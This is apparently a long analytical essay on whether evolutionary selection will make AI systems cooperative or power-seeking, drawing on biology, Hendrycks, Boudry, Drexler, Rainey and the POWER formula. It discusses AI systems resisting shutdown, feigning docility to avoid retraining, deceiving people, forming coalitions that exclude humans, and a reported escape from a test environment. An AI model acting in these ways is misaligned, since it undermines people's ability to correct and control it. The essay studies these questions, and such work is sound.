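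Vendrov later extended his argument to coalitions. He suggested that evolution selects for building coalitions at higher levels of organisation and for joining them at lower levels, a process he tentatively compared to domestication. He pointed to the Persian and Roman empires, which were known for their leniency towards local religions and customs. Those empires offered their subject communities something, but they also conquered them, so it is hard to classify them as cooperators rather than power-seekers.

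How these definitions apply also depends on the period considered. A conflict may be zero-sum or worse while it lasts and still establish an order that produces more than the old one. One commenter noted that even a dictatorship is not zero-sum in this sense. An observer who counts only the fighting will call the winner a power-seeker, even if the following fifty years may justify calling it a cooperator.

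LessWrong's *Coordination / Cooperation* page gives a rival definition from game theory, in which cooperation means several actors maximising their collective value despite the temptation of a larger short-term gain at the others' expense. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Vendrov's definition doesn't require this temptation. Drivers who keep to the same side of the road have a positive-sum interaction, but nobody gains by switching sides, so the page treats this as easy coordination. The game-theoretic definition also requires someone to specify the collective, because the raid maximises the collective value of A and B alone, while the trade maximises the collective value of all three once C is included.

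Selection may well favour cooperation *within some group*, but the safety conclusion follows only if that group includes people and "power-seeking" means the same thing throughout the argument. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will acquire resources and other means to their goals, and they can do that by trading. Even if selection eliminated every system that started zero-sum conflicts, the survivors could keep accumulating power peacefully until nobody could refuse their terms.

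### Definitions from evolutionary biology

Biologists have had similar arguments for decades and have more precise terms. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) aimed to end disputes that arose only because people used the same word for different things. They call a behaviour social if it affects the fitness of both the individual that performs it (the actor) and another individual (the recipient). W. D. Hamilton had sorted such behaviours by whether each party gains or loses, and West and colleagues named the case in which both gain "mutual benefit".

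| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Gains and losses here are changes in an individual's own number of surviving offspring over its lifetime. An act that brings a loss today and a larger gain next year is therefore mutually beneficial. West and colleagues reject the common term "reciprocal altruism" for the exchange of favours, since an animal that helps another and is later helped in return gains overall. Not all biologists draw the same boundaries. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, counts a helpful act as altruistic even if the actor loses nothing.

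West and colleagues count a behaviour that benefits a recipient as cooperation only if it is "selected for because of its beneficial effect on the recipient", at least in part. An elephant produces dung to get rid of waste, so it is not cooperating with the dung beetle that benefits. Similarly, if two species of bacteria happen to feed on each other's waste, neither is cooperating. But if one species evolves to produce more waste because this feeds the other, which then produces more waste in return, the extra production is cooperation.

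This condition separates two kinds of helpful AI that look alike. Suppose customers keep an assistant because it saves them time. Its helpfulness is then part of why it spreads, and should last as long as customers can recognise help and act on that. Now suppose a self-copying program deletes rival malware from the computers it infects, to have them to itself. The owners benefit as the beetle does. If the program found a better use for the rival malware, selection would not preserve the benefit.

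The definition creates a problem for forecasters, however. If behaviour counts as cooperation only when selection favours it for its effect on others, then "selection favours cooperation" is true by definition. It fails the independence test for much the same reason as the loosest version of "selfish". The reference to selection is useful for West and colleagues' purpose, which was to classify existing behaviours and explain what maintains them. A forecaster should start with the behaviour, such as giving users accurate answers even though this takes extra computing time, and then ask whether selection favours it and why.

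Vendrov and Hendrycks both expect behaviour that benefits the actor's lineage to spread, which puts them both in the top row of the four-way table. They disagree about whether the recipient will usually gain or lose, and no general principle of selection settles that. The table counts gains and losses in offspring, so it needs adjusting before it applies to people who use AI. An accountant whose software saves her an hour a day benefits, but she won't necessarily have more children. The effect on the AI can still be measured in copies, but the effect on people needs another measure, such as money, health or freedom to choose. That measure must stay the same throughout an argument.

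West and colleagues also correct a mistake about exploitation. Hendrycks, following the biologist John Maynard Smith, writes that altruism tends not to last, because selfish individuals who exploit altruists end up fitter than the altruists. Whether the selfish individuals are fitter depends on whom they are compared with. Suppose individuals interact in pairs, each with a baseline fitness of 1. A cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to produce 3 units, which the pair shares equally.

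| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness if one cooperates | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fitness if one defects | 2.5 | 1 |

In a mixed pair the defector ends up with 2.5 and the cooperator with 1.5, so the defector has exploited its partner. But an individual does better by cooperating whatever its partner does. If pairs form at random, cooperators spread, because selection depends on fitness relative to the whole population rather than to one's partner. Some writers call this behaviour "weakly altruistic" because the cooperator ends up with less than its partner, but West and colleagues class it as mutual benefit. If the shared benefit were 1.5 instead of 3, a cooperator would give up 1 and get back only 0.75, its half of the benefit, and defectors would spread.

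### Hamilton's rule

Sterile worker ants leave no offspring at all, so their labour can't be mutually beneficial in this sense. Hamilton's explanation was that an individual can also pass on its genes by helping relatives reproduce. His rule states that selection favours a helpful act when

r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the actor gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same gene. Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that another animal has three more.

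| Recipient | r | r × b | Does it exceed the cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 0.75 | No |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No |
| Unrelated individual | 0 | 0 | No |

The rule doesn't require animals to recognise their relatives. As West and colleagues explain, if offspring settle close to where they were born, an animal that helps its neighbours indiscriminately will mostly be helping kin. The rule can also favour help between non-relatives. A single gene might produce both a visible marker, such as a green beard, and a tendency to help anyone else who has one. Biologists call this a greenbeard effect and consider it much rarer than help based on ordinary kinship.

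For AI systems, both routes look easier than they are for animals. Exact copies of a program are as related as identical twins, at least in a population that also contains other programs, so selection could favour a program that sacrifices itself whenever its copies gain more than it loses. Software might also recognise its own kind by inspecting code, which is harder to fake than a visible trait such as a beard. Game theorists have shown that programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. In the simplest version, each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Later researchers have looked for ways to extend cooperation to programs that aren't exact copies, but the method relies on reading source code, which people don't have.

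### Whether cooperation would extend to people

Hendrycks argues that AI systems would cooperate with one another but not with people. The argument starts from reciprocity, the exchange of favours, either directly between two parties that meet repeatedly or indirectly through reputation. Reciprocity works only if the expected return is worth what the helper gives up. An AI system about as capable as a person might gain from exchanging favours with people, but Hendrycks argues that people will have little to offer once AI systems are far more capable. People rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them. AI systems would still have plenty to offer one another, so reciprocity could flourish among them without including people.

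On kinship, Hendrycks argues that helping people wouldn't help an AI system propagate its own information, because people and AI systems are too different. He adds that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and would not want AI systems to treat them as people treat cows. He states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller for selection to favour helping. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, because with a relatedness of zero, no benefit to the recipient can make up for a cost to the actor.

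In his account, competition between groups does no better for people, because groups of AI systems that include people would lose to groups without them unless the people added something. Where selection between groups does favour kindness, it tends to be kindness only towards members of the same group. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack others. It is also doubtful that selection between groups would be strong enough to matter. According to West and colleagues, Maynard Smith found that the original form of group selection fails if more than one migrant per group goes on to reproduce elsewhere. Companies that copy each other's AI systems would easily exceed that limit.

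The kinship argument is sound, but kinship isn't the most likely reason for AI systems to serve people. As long as people choose which systems to copy, a system can benefit its own lineage by helping them without being related to them, just as wheat benefits from being useful to farmers. The reciprocity argument is harder to answer, because it concerns a future in which AI systems no longer need people, even to copy them. Hendrycks's forecast therefore depends on people losing control of copying, or losing the ability to tell which systems benefit them.

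Some writers think that powerful AI systems would cooperate anyway. One argument is that however strong an AI is, it might someday meet something stronger, so it should treat weaker parties as it would want to be treated. This precaution is worthwhile only if the stronger party would learn of the AI's good behaviour and reward it. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes further and describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor" in complex adaptive systems, a state they tend towards from many starting points, with defection as the pathological exception. In the pair example above, however, reducing the shared benefit from 3 to 1.5 made defection the attractor.

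A 2026 version of the case relies more on morality than on payoffs. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes the AI researcher davidad's view that good AI systems will form a defensive coalition because they are all good in the same way, whereas rogue systems differ from one another. Gabriel Alfour sharply disagreed in one of the dialogues where davidad developed the idea. Hendrycks had earlier argued that relying on AI systems to become moral by themselves requires three beliefs: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans when AI systems apply them, and that the systems will act on them. He thought betting humanity's future on all three would be folly. Davidad has a more specific reason for optimism, which is how well recent models answer his questions about wisdom. But good answers are evidence about what models understand, and the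 coalition depends on what they would do for one another and for people when it put them at a disadvantage.

### Changing the payoffs

The more practical reply to Hendrycks is that people can change how much cooperation benefits those who cooperate, a point he emphasises himself. He considers incentives, artificial consciences and institutions more promising than kinship or reciprocity (the exchange of favours). West and colleagues likewise treat reciprocity as only one of many ways that helping can directly benefit the helper, along with punishment, policing and sanctions, and they report doubts that reciprocity matters much outside humans.

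Suppose helping a person lowers an AI system's fitness by 1 unit, and there is an even chance that the person returns the favour. At first, the returned favour adds 3 units. Later, as AI systems become more capable, it adds only 1. A regulator then introduces a penalty of 2 units for refusing to help, and catches half of the refusals.

| | Average result of helping | Average result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
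| Repayment worth 3 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Repayment worth 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Repayment worth 1, with penalty | −0.5 | −1 |

The middle row shows Hendrycks's prediction that reciprocity fails once people have little to offer. In the bottom row people still have little to offer, but the penalty makes helping the better choice again. The AI system needn't understand or fear the penalty. If the regulator fines companies whose agents mistreat people, and the companies stop copying those agents, selection favours agents that help people.

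A penalty works only if somebody can impose it. Vendrov lists conditions under which an environment should select for cooperation, and one is that parties can easily hurt but not easily destroy each other. People can switch off, retrain or stop buying today's AI systems, so the first half of that condition holds. If AI systems became able to resist, it would no longer hold, and the bottom row of the table would revert to the middle one. Vendrov's other conditions include overlapping values, gains from trade, fast communication and ways to make binding commitments, such as legal systems or showing one's code. Several of these are likely to be stronger between AI systems than between AI systems and people. Two copies of a model share exactly the same values and can exchange information far faster than a person can read it. The conditions that Vendrov hopes will favour cooperation might therefore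 favour cooperation among AI systems that leaves people out, much as Hendrycks predicts.

Incentives can also reward the wrong behaviour. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a drowning child from the Seine. It rescued another child and received another steak, and people eventually realised that it was pushing children into the river. An AI system rewarded for each problem it solves for a customer could similarly learn to create problems to solve, and its record would look excellent. An incentive to cooperate has to depend on whether people end up better off overall, which is much harder to measure than the number of rescues.

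Institutions could include AI systems among the enforcers. Hendrycks considers coalitions of AI systems alongside human regulators, drawing on what anthropologists call a reverse-dominance hierarchy, in which the weaker members of a group band together to stop anyone who tries to dominate them. Vendrov likewise expects well-coordinated coalitions to detect power-seekers early and destroy them. Such a coalition would protect people if its members had reason to treat an attack on people as an attack on themselves. In the example of A, B and C, B would have to gain more from defending C against A than from taking half the proceeds of a raid. Vendrov acknowledges that nothing guarantees this, and that a superintelligence built from coalitions might respect human values no more than people respect the values of ants.

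## The case that these words run different things together

Hendrycks and Vendrov disagree about what selection favours, but both assume that power-seeking and cooperation are things it can favour. One reader of Vendrov's essay rejected that assumption, writing that power-seeking, cooperation and agency are all "vague behaviour patterns" and that it makes little sense to ask which of them the world selects for.

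The reader preferred to describe the larger system that forms when smaller ones interact. Cooperating cells form a human body, ants a colony, and people a company or a society. Power-seeking also creates a larger system, but one member dominates the rest. The two kinds of system differ in how their parts communicate and in who controls whom. There are then three separate questions: which kind outcompetes the other, which kind AI development is likely to produce, and which kind is morally better. The reader expected the answers to depend partly on properties of the whole system, such as how quickly it adapts and how much information it can process.

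Suppose two groups of AI agents run warehouses. In one group any agent can swap tasks with any other, and in the other a single agent assigns every task. An engineer could stop a conveyor belt in each warehouse, time how long deliveries take to recover, and only then find out which design other warehouses copy. The same kind of description works for the alliance of A and B against C, which counted as both cooperation and power-seeking under Vendrov's definitions. A and B run the resulting system jointly and C has no say in it, whether we call that cooperation or power-seeking.

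Vagueness alone is not a good reason to give up a word, though. "Tall" has no exact cutoff, but biologists can measure height and find out whether selection favours it. Ambiguity is a bigger problem. "Selfish" had several meanings in Hendrycks's argument, and evidence for one was not evidence for another. A writer can avoid this by choosing one meaning and keeping to it, and the reader's replacement terms need the same treatment. If an observer judges how adaptable a system is by whether it survives, "adaptable systems survive" is true by definition. A fast and efficient system could also give people no say, so measuring its efficiency would not settle whether to fear it.

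### Degrees of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich make a similar complaint about the term "natural selection". Lewontin's three conditions give only a minimal definition, and a process can satisfy them while having little else in common with the evolution of wild animals. They describe the differences using Godfrey-Smith's 2009 idea of a "Darwinian space", in which each evolving population has a position along several dimensions. "Paradigmatic" cases of natural selection lie in one region, and "marginal" cases lie further away. Slime moulds are marginal because they have no clear division between reproductive cells and other cells, and empires because they grow and shrink without clearly having offspring.

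| Dimension | Paradigmatic natural selection | AI development, according to Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and recombination | Unclear, but probably includes deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Partly from rivals and older products |
| Direction | Blind | Guided by people who foresee some of the effects |

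Another dimension is how far success depends on an individual's own features. An assistant that comes installed on every new phone may outsell a better one, in which case its success is weak evidence of which traits selection favours.

Inheritance from rivals weakens the link between a lineage's success and the spread of its traits. In the Price equation example, four of the ten systems carried a trait and left 3 copies each, while the other six left 2 each. With faithful copying, the trait's share rose from 40% to 50%. If the trait is a published technique and half of the non-carriers' 12 copies adopt it, its share rises to 75%. Selection accounts for 10 percentage points of that increase and borrowing for 25. A safety feature could spread widely in this way even if the firms that invented it had won few extra customers.

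Boudry and Friederich consider direction the most important dimension. Intelligent agents can direct both variation and selection, but Boudry and Friederich think directing selection has larger consequences, because a breeder can produce docile animals from purely random mutations by choosing the docile ones each generation. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology but reply that the difference matters for forecasting what AI systems will be like.

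The idea of a Darwinian space isn't enough to make a forecast, because it doesn't specify how far a process can be from the paradigmatic region before selfishness stops being likely. The dimensions can also suggest different outcomes. A rogue developer could use great foresight to breed AI systems for the most dangerous traits imaginable, and the process would be barely Darwinian. A forecaster therefore learns more from individual dimensions, especially who controls copying and what they want, than from how Darwinian the process is overall.

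### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals rather than wild ones. They count something as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, while commercial AI models are fully domesticated. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

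One objection is that competition may force developers to release systems that none of them would have chosen. Boudry and Friederich reply by pointing to two other dangerous technologies, air travel and nuclear energy. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because governments regulate it. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although critics once predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

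These cases refute the idea that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they resemble AI only partly. Plane crashes kill the airline's own customers and are widely reported, whereas an AI system can harm people other than its buyer, or do harm that nobody traces back to it. Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences. General-purpose AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't list every way it might fail. Engineers also don't fully understand how a trained model produces its outputs. Boudry and Friederich respond to this second point by noting that breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. But breeders had accidents too, as when potato varieties turned poisonous after a dormant gene became active again.

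In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers what happens when thousands of people modify freely available models for their own purposes. He compares them to medieval farmers and dog owners, who produced many different breeds without a central breeding programme. Having many breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems converge on one type, such as a power-hungry one. This is a good argument against a uniform outcome but a weaker one against the worst outcome, because more breeders also make it more likely that at least one wants something dangerous. Boudry accepts that some breeders will, and compares them to tobacco companies that made cigarettes more addictive. He objects only to blaming evolution for harm that people intended or tolerated.

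The definition of "domestication" is disputed. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, report that none of the many existing definitions reliably separates domestic populations from others. They also consider definitions based on human control too narrow, since domestic species have emerged from a wider variety of interactions. For AI, it is safer to ask who approves each new copy than to ask whether a system is domesticated.

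Domestication can also be reversed. The biology review *Getting Back to Nature* describes how domesticated animals and plants have returned to life outside human control, even though domestication can leave them less fit for it. This is why Boudry and Friederich's reassurance is conditional. They would expect AI systems to strive for dominance and resist being switched off if the systems reproduced without supervision and competed for survival over many generations, and they agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger. They quote a thought experiment by Domingos in which an army fences off a huge area and lets millions of robots fight for control of a factory. The winners build their successors, and the robots become smarter and deadlier with each generation.

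Even then, selection need not be blind. Boudry and Friederich ask why AI systems far more intelligent than people would leave their own development to trial and error when they could plan it. They acknowledge that such planning would replace natural selection without removing the danger, because the outcome would then depend on what the systems planned for.

Boudry has since gone further, writing that some AI systems will plausibly go feral, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a true catastrophe. The comparison holds only while defenders have tools about as capable as the systems they are hunting. Boudry assumes they will, since he expects well-behaved AI systems to do much of the hunting.

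### Selfish genes and selfish individuals

Biologists also call genes "selfish", which can add to the confusion. The metaphor, which Richard Dawkins made famous in 1976, treats a gene as if it were working to spread copies of itself, because a gene can persist for many generations while the organisms that carry it die. Dawkins stressed that selfish genes can build altruistic individuals, such as the social insects that die defending their hive.

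Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a developer sells two versions of an assistant, one that accepts shutdown and one that resists it, and customers buy three copies of the first for every copy of the second. The parameter settings that make an assistant accept shutdown will spread. From a gene's-eye view those settings are "selfish" replicators, but each assistant built from them lets people shut it down. Anyone who inferred selfish individuals from selfish replicators would wrongly expect these assistants to resist shutdown.

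Boudry and Friederich think the metaphor is rarely useful under domestication. Breeders' taste already explains a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, so there is little need to describe the dog's genes as manipulating breeders. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for higher levels of THC, its main psychoactive ingredient. Boudry answers that if AI manipulates people only in the sense that cannabis does, the worry extends familiar ones about addiction.

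Addiction is a serious worry, however, and asking which replicator benefits can be informative here. For culture, Boudry and Friederich themselves recommend what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "meme's eye view", which treats a habit or belief as the replicator. They find it especially useful for explaining habits and beliefs that spread against people's interests, such as addictions and superstitions. A user may deliberately choose a companion chatbot without choosing the dependence that keeps them subscribed. Selection is then guided for one trait and nearly blind for another, even though the same person makes the choice.

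Boudry and Friederich's definition of selfishness in an individual AI requires situational awareness, meaning some conception of what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. Such a system is selfish to the extent that its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. This definition passes the independence test, because a system could have this goal and fail to survive, or lack it and spread widely.

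It also shapes how Boudry and Friederich answer the objection that a selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it could escape being bred into docility by pretending to be docile. They reply that this presupposes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. The reply works against an argument that relies on selection alone. But an AI could have a reason to pretend without valuing its own survival. A system that cared only about completing some project might hide this to avoid retraining. That possibility comes from instrumental convergence, which they explicitly leave aside.

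### Selection for usefulness

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what makes something matter to a living thing. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if the process stops. Natural selection has therefore given organisms internal mechanisms that reject a harmful option before it can kill them, as when an animal spits out a bitter berry. A language model produces answers for other people instead of maintaining itself. If its electricity failed, Heylighen argues, it would stop and do nothing to restore the supply.

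On this account, people select technologies for usefulness, which Heylighen defines as how well they achieve their users' goals "or more generally" satisfy their users' preferences. AI systems therefore have "acquired preferences" and lack "inherent values", and nothing in their selection or training would give them a desire for power. Heylighen expects the opposite fault, sycophancy, in which they slavishly please the user. Chatbots have already encouraged some people with unrealistic beliefs to become more extreme, and Heylighen cites cases of psychosis and suicide.

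Usefulness is a better-defined trait than selfishness, as long as nobody measures it by sales. But Heylighen's definition has two parts, achieving goals and satisfying preferences, which can conflict. A patient who wants to hear that a lump is harmless may prefer the chatbot that says so, even though the patient's goal is to stay alive. Selection for achieving goals would favour the accurate chatbot, while selection for satisfying preferences might favour the reassuring one.

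The argument also concludes that, because AI systems did not arise through natural selection, they will not try to preserve themselves. But natural selection is not the only possible source of self-preserving behaviour. Heylighen holds that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. That text also contains many people who are ambitious or afraid of dying, so models could learn to imitate those motives too. Testers can observe whether an AI system would act to keep itself running, but they cannot infer the answer from how it originated.

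### Goals and deception

Boudry also pursued the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which in 2026 published his commentary on evolvable AI and a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. They disagree about how close it is, and much of that disagreement is about whether words such as "goal" and "deception" apply to current systems.

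In *What Does AI Want?*, written after the exchange, Boudry distinguishes two senses of "goal". The goals of evolved creatures are bundles of drives that hold in every context, belong to a coherent self and include a deep impulse to stay alive. The goals of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. Boudry thinks most AI takeover scenarios start with the second sense and end with the first. If so, they clearly fail the constancy test. But a goal could combine features of both. An agent could pursue one target for months, across many contexts, without any impulse to stay alive for its own sake. A warning about such agents would not depend on confusing the two senses.

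Boudry treats deception in the same way. In biology, he writes, deception means transmitting false information to benefit the deceiver's own survival or reproduction, and it does not require conscious intent. A moth does not understand its deceptive markings, but the genes for them become more common if the markings fool predators. Boudry argues that a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone. He therefore regards its false statements as only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot's professions of undying love are only the appearance of romantic feeling.

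In their reply, Müller and colleagues credited Boudry with proposing that deception emerges from training. They argued that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, especially when the systems can act as agents. But Boudry denies that training produces deception, at least the kind that serves a system's own ends. The two sides use different definitions, since Müller and colleagues are concerned with what false statements can achieve and Boudry with whom they benefit.

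Boudry's definition of deception is reasonable for explaining moths, but for forecasting it has the same defect as the biologists' definition of cooperation. If false signals count as deception only when they benefit the sender's survival or reproduction, selection favours deception almost by definition. A forecaster needs a term that describes only a behaviour, such as giving users answers that conflict with the system's own records.

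Boudry's claim that deception has no effect on a model's propagation is also in some tension with *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he argues that deception lowers an AI's fitness because laboratories retrain the model and select against the behaviour in later releases. But laboratories can respond only to deception that they notice, so whether a deceptive tendency survives into the next release depends partly on how well the deception works. Even if the outcome makes no difference to the individual model, the tendency is subject to the kind of feedback loop that Boudry finds in the moth's genes. He could fairly answer that evolution cannot build anything complex in a few releases, and that a genuinely Darwinian account needs deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations.

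Others in the debate think the vocabulary matters less than the behaviour. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended talk of AI motivations as "useful and predictive" and said that practitioners inside the leading laboratories use it routinely. According to Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI does not have wants of its own, but argue that people can reason about it as though it did. One reader answered Boudry's essay by citing an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reader argued that a system needs no malice to do such things, only great competence at pursuing its task.

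Boudry concedes part of this, writing that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough and that a virus can wreak havoc without wanting to kill anyone. Someone who loses money to a false statement loses the same amount whether or not the system that produced it had interests. A regulator could likewise ban a behaviour without deciding what to call it.

How we describe a system still matters for predicting what it will do next. If a model lies because its instructions resemble a story about a rogue AI, it should stop when someone rewrites them in neutral language. If it lies because lying advances an aim it pursues in many situations, the rewriting should make little difference, and the model should change tactics when one lie fails. Testers can vary the wording and the obstacles separately to see which pattern appears. "As though it had goals" is a useful description only if the second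 one does. The Google researcher Séb Krier has similarly argued that the AI Futures Project assumes in its scenarios that each capable AI will be a unified entity with drives of its own. The group replied that it predicts many AIs with many different goals. As Boudry points out, this doesn't address whether any one of them is coherent enough to have goals.

### What is being selected

If many AI products are not single, coherent systems, it may be unclear what a forecast that "selection will favour power-seeking AI" is about. The technology researcher Eric Drexler develops this problem from the principle that what a process selects determines what exists. Evolution selects whole organisms, which must stay alive to reproduce, so every animal's abilities developed to serve survival. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that AI development selects different things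 by different standards.

| What developers or algorithms select | What they select it for |
|---|---|
| Parameter settings | Fewer errors on training tasks |
| Architectures | Efficient learning and good performance |
| Training procedures | Reliably producing useful systems |
| Datasets | Producing the desired behaviour |

The right-hand column does not include an individual system's survival. Often it is hard to identify an individual that could survive. A travel-booking service might use one model to interpret a request, a second to search for flights and a third to check the result, each running for only a few seconds. In what Drexler calls fleet learning, many copies of a system share updates based on their combined experience, so knowledge persists even if individual copies do not. He concludes that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence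 to a task when someone gives them one.

However, selection can produce traits that nobody selected for, and Drexler's own essay describes how. Language models learn to predict the writing of people who value their lives and pursue power, so they learn those patterns of behaviour and can reproduce them when the context prompts them, which Drexler calls mimicry. In a note he lists other possible sources of self-preserving behaviour, including reinforcement learning, designs that maintain a goal over time and economic pressure on combinations of AI and corporations. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers can change. This conclusion is weaker than his title suggests. It implies that developers can avoid power-seeking, but doesn't establish how often they will do so when persistent agents are more profitable.

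The last item on Drexler's list raises the possibility that the relevant unit is larger than any AI system. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has studied this in several papers. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argued that people and their AI devices could together become a unit that selection acts on, if each child inherited a device containing a copy of what the parents' devices had learned. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) extended the idea to the growing interdependence of people and AI more generally.

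*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out three routes. In the first, AI systems persist and improve without reproducing, and change the conditions in which people live and have children. Rainey places today's language models here, describing them as having "persistence without descent". In the second, AI systems form lineages of their own and enter partnerships with people, as independent microbes once merged to form complex cells. In the third, AI becomes part of what parents pass on to their children. Only the second and third routes create a combined unit that itself varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. So on Rainey's account, the standard selection arguments do not yet apply to combinations of people and AI, but they could if the rules of inheritance changed.

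Rainey suggests that businesses may already provide good conditions for such a change. Companies vary and compete, but they do not usually reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If a company's routines, knowledge and decision-making were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site and recruit new staff around it. The new organisation would resemble its parent, and the market would start to select among combinations of business and AI. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also predicts that some institutions will become hybrids of people and AI, and that others will consist only of AI agents where these are faster or cheaper.

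Suppose two such businesses differ in one rule. In the first, staff can overrule the AI system, and each site opens two new sites a year. In the second, staff must follow the system's decisions, and each site opens three. If every new site keeps its parent's rule and no site closes, the number of sites triples each year in the first business and quadruples in the second. Starting from one site each, after five years there are 243 sites where staff can overrule the system and 1,024 where they cannot. People would have lost control at about four sites in five, although every AI system was obedient, did the work its owners wanted and had no goal of gaining power. Each system would also count as domesticated, because people approved every copy.

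In this example the trait that spreads belongs to the organisation, so a test of the AI system alone would miss it. Rainey warns that evolution gives no advantage to the partner that started an association. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply energy to complex cells, were independent bacteria. They lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, which descends from the other partner. Rainey describes the analysis of people and AI as speculative. The business example depends on new branches inheriting their parent company's rules more faithfully than ordinary companies' new branches do. Researchers could measure that by comparing how far branches with and without a shared AI system drift from their founding company's practices.

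## Defining power, and whether most goals favour seeking it

In the business example, staff lost control although no AI system wanted power. Whether selection favoured power there depends on what "power" means. If it means the ability to get what one wants, nobody can tell how powerful an agent is without knowing its goals, and "agents seek power" means almost the same as "agents seek what they want". Forecasters rarely know what a future AI system will want, so they need a measure of power that doesn't require knowing its goals. Researchers disagree about how well such a measure can work.

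*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to define power. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and its formula, called POWER, averages over many goals instead of assuming one.

### The POWER formula

The formula applies to a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. The model has a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more total reward.

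The POWER of a state s is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ to the power t times as much as a reward now, so an agent with γ near 1 is very patient.
- R(s) is the reward for being in state s. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't affect it.
- V*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting from s can expect if its goal is R.
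- E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, which someone has to choose.
- (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that can earn a reward of 1 at every future step, whatever its goal, has a POWER of 1.

One action is then defined as more power-seeking than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. This definition doesn't require the agent to intend to gain power or anyone else to lose it.

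### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a hub, from which the agent can move to any of three end states and stay there permanently. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1.

In shutdown, the agent receives the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so shutdown's POWER is 1/2. From the hub, the agent picks the best of three end states. The highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the hub's POWER is 3/4. Going to the hub is therefore the power-seeking action.

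Going to the hub is also optimal for most goals. A patient agent gives little weight to its single step at the hub, so it heads for whichever end state has the highest reward. There are four end states, counting shutdown, and each is equally likely to be the best. Three of them lie beyond the hub, so going there is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. The earlier figure of 3/4 was an average reward, and it matches this share of goals only because shutdown is a single state. An impatient agent, with γ near 0, would compare only the next two states and would prefer the hub for just half of reward functions.

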